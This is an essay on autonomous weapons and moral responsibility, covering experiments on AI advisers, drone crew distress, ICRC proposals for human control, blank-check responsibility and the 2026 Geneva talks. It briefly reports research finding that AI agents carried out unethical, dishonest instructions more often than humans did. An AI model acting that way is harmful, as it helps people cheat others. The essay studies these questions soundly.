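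Human advisers may sway moral decisions as much as robots do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a person as their adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. About half of each group changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. No group went without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. But the study gives no reason to think that the robot weakened their judgement more than a person did.

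Experiments on money come closer to testing the moral buffer, because they give people a motive to shift responsibility to a machine. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants, which Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature*. People behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to an AI, and the AI carried out unethical instructions more often than human agents did. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give away gave less. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it, as were people with stronger concern for others, who presumably had more guilt to avoid.

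This is the best behavioural evidence that people seek out a moral buffer. However, the participants chose whether to involve the AI, so some may have involved it because they already meant to keep more. Approving a strike is also very different from keeping money, since an officer seldom gains personally from a strike.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* concerns blame by onlookers. It presented 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany with a scenario based on Sparrow's example of surrendering soldiers. A human pilot bombs the soldiers in one version, and an AI system does in the other. In both, a General Smith sent the aircraft. The responses can help show whether the public would want to hold somebody accountable, but not whether a real commander in General Smith's position would feel responsible for the deaths.

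### Patriot missiles and target lists in Gaza

Field evidence is more realistic but harder to interpret. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had misclassified the aircraft as a hostile missile. These incidents are good evidence that automated classification and human supervision can fail together, but they do not show that the crews felt less responsible. People who believed a missile was coming towards them could have fired and still felt fully responsible for the decision.

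People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification.

In Gaza, Israel's forces have used Gospel and Lavender, which are AI decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, to recommend targets. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to consider a target from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If the early reports were right, the operators had little more real choice than Faas's participants who had only one available action. If the later account is right, commanders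 had already made the main moral decision when they set the level of confidence. We can't tell from either account what the operators or the commanders felt.

The concern extends to other armed forces. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military reportedly used its Maven system to get information to commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. The ICRC had warned in 2018 that over-reliance on such tools would "diminish the meaning of the consequent human decision". The decision can lose meaning in this way even if the person who approves the strike feels fully responsible for it.

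### Distress among drone crews

Research collected in *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) suggests that distance does not reliably dull the conscience of crews who kill with remotely piloted drones. One study found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in diagnoses such as post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. A review reported more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. A former wing commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada said that the fighting was "not really 8,000 miles away, it's 18 inches away", because the crews watch their targets on a screen.

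The crews' distress is hard to reconcile with any simple theory that distance makes people feel less responsible for killing. But long shifts or isolation could also cause depression, so a diagnosis does not show that someone feels guilty. Drone crews also take part in every stage of an attack and may watch a person for a long time before killing him. An autonomous weapon could take over both the watching and the decision to kill, so its users may not react as drone crews do.

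Alexander, a US Navy officer, nevertheless expects some users of autonomous weapons to suffer "moral injury", damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. He thinks people can become morally "enmeshed" with the machines they work with. He draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool form a new "collective" when they act together. He also cites bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots, mourned them when they were destroyed and occasionally risked their own lives to protect them.

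These stories show that people get attached to robots, but grieving for a robot is different from feeling guilty about something it did. Alexander's better argument comes from moral luck, the idea that we judge people partly for things outside their control. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think it strange if the driver felt no worse than a bystander. Alexander suggests that the owner of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian would feel something similar, and so might an operator whose weapon killed the wrong people.

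The example shows that people can feel responsible without being to blame, so an operator could feel guilty without having chosen the target. It does not show how many operators would feel this guilt, or how strongly. Alexander calls his argument a "theoretical exploration" and claims only that some operators will suffer moral injury.

### Remorse and restraint

Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, have almost the opposite fear. Defenders of autonomous weapons often say that machines would not kill out of rage or panic. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. They use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how people lose their inhibitions against violence:

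1. *Authorisation*: a legitimate authority orders or approves the violence, so those who carry it out leave the moral question to their superiors.
2. *Routinisation*: the work becomes a series of familiar tasks, with fewer occasions to decide anything and more attention to detail than to meaning.
3. *Dehumanisation*: people stop seeing the victims as human beings to whom moral rules apply. Those who do the killing may also lose their sense of themselves as people who make choices.

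They argue that autonomous weapons intensify all three. The machine's seemingly superior calculations take the place of a commander's order, its speed leaves little time for doubt, and its software reduces a person to a pattern in data. This combines the moral buffer, automation bias and the division of labour in a single process.

Renic and Schwarz draw their evidence from history. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, which encouraged soldiers to count civilians as enemies. The US drone programme began with a promise to kill confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but its standards slipped as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said the programme "starts giving you the illusion that it is not war". Renic and Schwarz stress that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide, and that systematic killing does not require any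 particular technology. So their examples make the danger plausible, but cannot show how much autonomy would add to it.

Their own opening example also supports Alexander. Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who became a psychiatric patient, felt immense guilt over his fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, even though he had every opportunity to see himself as a small part of a vast operation.

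The two accounts are compatible because they mostly concern different moments. Alexander is concerned with what operators will suffer after an attack, while Renic and Schwarz are concerned with what would have held them back before it. The American drone programme seems to have produced both distressed crews and falling standards. Alexander himself quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who writes that troops in distant forms of warfare often feel detached at the time and may not come to terms with what they did until long after their service. An officer could therefore activate an autonomous weapon with little thought and feel deep remorse ten years later. Her remorse would show that her sense of responsibility had survived, but it would have come too late to make her choose a smaller area, wait for better information or call off the attack.

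## Human control as a remedy

In 2018 the ICRC called for human control over autonomous weapons rather than a ban on all of them. It said control is sufficient when there is a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack. Diplomats usually call this "meaningful human control", a phrase that the NGO Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) attribute the phrase's appeal partly to its "constructive ambiguity", which lets delegations agree on it without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins.

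The ambiguity makes the requirement for human control hard to apply. The ICRC defines the right control as whatever type and degree "preserves human agency and upholds moral responsibility". A commander who wants to know how long her weapon may loiter must therefore first work out what upholds her responsibility, which is itself in dispute.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to give the phrase more content by setting two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under "tracing", at least one person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A weapon that broke off its attack when a tank's crew surrendered might meet both conditions, even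 if nobody had chosen that tank as a target. The two conditions require less than the ICRC's argument about intent seems to require.

### What each limit can do

When an officer plans to send a loitering munition over a valley to destroy armoured vehicles, limits on targets, area, time and surroundings all leave her fewer possible attacks to think through before launch.

A limit on targets is most useful if it allows only what lawyers call military objectives by nature, such as radars, warships and missiles. A radar that is a lawful target at launch will almost certainly still be one an hour later. A lorry is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it for military action, and a civilian nearby may drive the same model. The limit fails when sensors mistake a civilian object for a permitted target, as in the ICRC's example of a bus that triggers a weapon meant for military personnel carriers.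 The limit also does not provide a reason for sinking one warship, with its crew, rather than another.

A time limit reduces the risk that the situation will change before the weapon strikes. During the ICRC's ten-minute flight, the valley will probably look much as it did when the officer studied it, but over a two-day loiter, refugees may arrive and the armoured unit may surrender. Duration alone is a poor measure, because a town can change more in ten minutes than the deep sea does in two days, and a swarm could make dozens of strikes during a short flight. In 2021 the ICRC added the scale of use to its list of limits, but it proposed no figures for any of them.

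Keeping the weapon away from civilians, for example by fencing off a compound, protects them and also makes the officer's forecast easier. But still nobody has considered the soldiers inside the fence individually, and the argument about intent applies to them too.

If a weapon is predictable, the officer knows what she is approving. The ICRC thinks the link between intent and outcome "would effectively be severed" if targeting were controlled by software of the kind Matthias described, which keeps learning after its tests. Fixed software avoids this problem, but its behaviour is still hard to predict in war. As the ICRC pointed out in October 2025, an enemy will try to hack and deceive the weapon, which makes it less reliable than in peacetime.

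Only supervision restores an operator's chance to judge the particular case. An operator who sees a targeted vehicle's crew climb out with their hands up can call off the attack. She needs a continuous picture of what is happening, a two-way link to the weapon and enough time to act. Almost all autonomous weapons now in service have a human supervisor who can intervene.

Supervision fails when the weapon acts faster than a person can. A ship's defensive gun may have to fire at a missile before anyone could approve the shot. If it picks the wrong target, the operator can only switch it off before it fires again. The ICRC thinks this risk may be acceptable, depending on how predictable the weapon is, where it operates and what it shoots at. The risk seems acceptable for a gun that fires only at missiles over open sea. The need for speed is a much weaker justification for a munition that hunts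 vehicles, because it could often wait a few seconds for approval. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that militaries may need to design and use such weapons so that they operate at human speed.

The larger difficulty is that supervision conflicts with the reasons armies want autonomy. The ICRC lists the military benefits that proponents claim, including faster attacks, weapons that keep working when the enemy jams communications, and swarms that need few operators. But a weapon whose communications are jammed cannot receive an order to stop, and one operator cannot follow forty drones. In the March 2026 edition of its legal paper, the ICRC asks for self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary". That ends the danger but doesn't add human judgement to the attacks that come before.

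### From "perhaps precluding" to a prohibition

In 2018 the ICRC wrote that the ethical concerns taken together could have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps precluding" anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It had not yet decided whether limits should take the form of law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC dropped the "perhaps" and asked states for binding rules:

1. A prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
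2. A prohibition on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people.
3. Limits on all the others, covering the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and human supervision.

The ICRC argued that human agency requires "effective human deliberation", without which nobody has made a morally responsible decision. This goes further than its earlier claim that autonomy "weakens" responsibility. The ban on unpredictable weapons also concerns accountability. If nobody can explain why a weapon struck a particular person, courts will struggle to hold anyone to account.

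The ICRC argued for the second ban on both ethical and legal grounds. On the legal side, it repeated its doubt that a target signature could exclude people who are surrendering or wounded. It added in support of the ban that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use except landmines. It warned that a software upgrade might be enough to change this, because some remote-controlled sentry guns already picked out people by themselves and needed a human only to authorise fire.

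The argument about intent does not easily justify the distinction between people and objects. The second ban would stop a weapon from targeting a soldier standing beside a tank, but not from targeting the tank with four soldiers inside. The user does not choose whom to kill in either case. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns cover every autonomous weapon that endangers people, and calls them "most acute" when people are the direct target. The legal argument explains the distinction better, since a tank is easier to classify than a person. On the moral argument alone, states should probably restrict attacks on crewed vehicles much more tightly than the proposal does.

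Since then the emphasis has shifted from ethics towards law. The ICRC sets the ethical concerns aside in its legal paper, though it insists in both the October 2025 version and the 2026 edition that states must address them "in addition to satisfying legal requirements". In June 2026 it published a short appeal to governments, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. The appeal gives the ethical case one line, about "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines", and does not use the phrase "moral responsibility". In 2021 the ICRC had put ethics first among its reasons for banning autonomous anti-personnel weapons, but in the appeal it lists these among the weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law.

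This is probably good tactics, since many governments would rather discuss law than ethics. But if engineers built a weapon that recognised surrender and injury as reliably as a good soldier does, much of the legal case for the ban would no longer hold, and the ban would have to rest mainly on the moral case.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose leaving the weapon free to choose and having a person of sufficiently high standing agree beforehand to answer for whatever it does. This "blank check" responsibility, as they call it, would hold even if nothing but the agreement connected that person to the deed. They offer it as an answer to Sparrow's worry that nobody could fairly take the blame. Anyone who wanted the prestige of high office would have to accept the risk of being held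 responsible.

With a blank check, someone senior enough to refuse the weapon would agree in advance to take the consequences of its use, so the families of the dead would know who is accountable. But a person can take the consequences of an act without being to blame for it, as a parent does when she pays for a window her child broke. The blank check secures accountability and makes the signatory morally responsible for signing. It is less clear that it makes her morally responsible for a killing she could neither foresee nor prevent.

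In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argue that responsibility is meaningful only if others attribute it fairly and the person accepts it as a judgement on her own character. Because autonomous weapons are unpredictable, anyone who accepts responsibility for them takes a "moral gambit", hoping that the weapon will behave as intended and accepting responsibility if it does not. Taddeo and Blanchard think this gambit may be justifiable for non-lethal systems but not for lethal ones, so their proposal does not justify the weapons that most concern the ICRC.

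Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for operations that are too fast for human thought, or so slow that nobody could keep paying attention. Commanders would deliberate before an operation and write down what the weapon may do in the situations they foresee. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide.

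This addresses the failure of supervision, because when nobody can decide within the second available, any deliberation has to happen beforehand. The medical comparison is weaker on consent, because a commander, unlike a patient, is deciding about other people's lives. Directives also get applied in situations their writers did not imagine. Grounded Curiosity disagrees with Devitt and argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use. That seems too strict for missile defence, but about right for a weapon that spends two days looking for vehicles.

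Bartek Chomanski objected to the moral gambit in *A Moral Bind?* (2023). He argued that because Taddeo and Blanchard mean it as a practical solution, it has to work in existing military institutions. The point applies to all three proposals. Officers work under orders, and one who must sign or lose her command has not freely accepted much responsibility. She risks little by signing if her superiors seldom punish anyone for a bad strike, but if they punish people often, ambitious officers may leave the signing to somebody with less power to refuse.

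Accepting responsibility in writing may well make commanders more careful the first time, but by the two-hundredth signature it may have become routine, and Renic and Schwarz warned that routine gives people fewer occasions to ask moral questions. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt less responsible when they had only one action open to them, and a signature doesn't add any options. Researchers could test the effect more directly by asking some commanders to accept responsibility in writing before a simulated mission, then seeing whether they demanded better information or chose a smaller area than the others did. Until there is such evidence, these proposals are better supported as ways to hold people responsible than as ways to make them careful.

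### The operator as crumple zone

Keeping a human in the system can also put too much of the blame on that human. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person has limited control over the automated system but absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

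One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Blame fell heavily on the operators, but their instruments had misled them. A control-room light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, and the valve was stuck open. Another case, which the ICRC had also cited, is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot failed.

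A badly drafted rule on human control could shift blame onto soldiers for attacks they barely controlled. Suppose a treaty requires a supervisor for every autonomous weapon but sets no minimum time for review. An army could then seat a corporal in front of a screen, give him two seconds to object and record his silence as approval. If the weapon hit a bus, investigators could hold him responsible even though he had almost no control and the officers who chose the area and the two-second window had a lot.

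Champagne and Tonkens's blank check looks like a deliberate moral crumple zone, because it assigns blame without control. They do assign the blame to volunteers in high office, though, whereas Elish's operators were simply the people nearest to the machine. Her cases suggest matching blame to power. Whoever sets the target signature, the area and the time should answer for those choices, and a supervisor should answer only for what she had the time, information and authority to stop.

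### What states have agreed

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, adopted eleven guiding principles. Under the second, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This treats responsibility and accountability as if they were the same. Another principle requires a responsible chain of human command and control. None of the principles requires a person to judge each attack, and because the second applies across the weapon's whole life cycle, a government can argue that careful design and testing count towards human responsibility.

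Supporters of a binding treaty want it to cover what the principles leave out. The ICRC argues that existing law leaves some questions unanswered and that common rules would spare developers legal risk and costly redesigns. It also thinks that stopping a weapon is far easier before armies depend on it, as when states banned blinding lasers in 1995. By the middle of the November 2026 review conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favor of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

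Some opponents think existing law and national measures are enough, which has long been Russia's view. The United States has also argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. The ICRC replies that this argument makes the wrong comparison. People use the weapons in both cases, so the question is whether they do better with weapons they aim at targets they have chosen or with weapons that find targets for them. The ICRC is right about the comparison but too quick to conclude that autonomy always weakens precision. A munition that recognises a tank up close might do less damage than a barrage of shells across the same field. The effect on precision will depend on the weapon and the place, which is a reason to test the claim rather than assume it is true or false.

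The conference ended in Geneva at 4:30 on the morning of Saturday 21 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had used the consensus rule to block formal negotiations all week, and that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts. Supporters such as Austria and Brazil softened their demands in the last hours for fear of leaving with nothing.

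The 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of government experts is due to report back in 2028. They did not decide whether the instrument will be binding, but its content matters at least as much for moral responsibility. A binding treaty that merely repeated the 2019 principles would still let the officer send her munition out for two days, whereas a voluntary standard, if armies followed it, would give her more to consider by setting a maximum flight time and a minimum time for a supervisor to object.

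The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's (2026) *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) published her speech under the heading that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".
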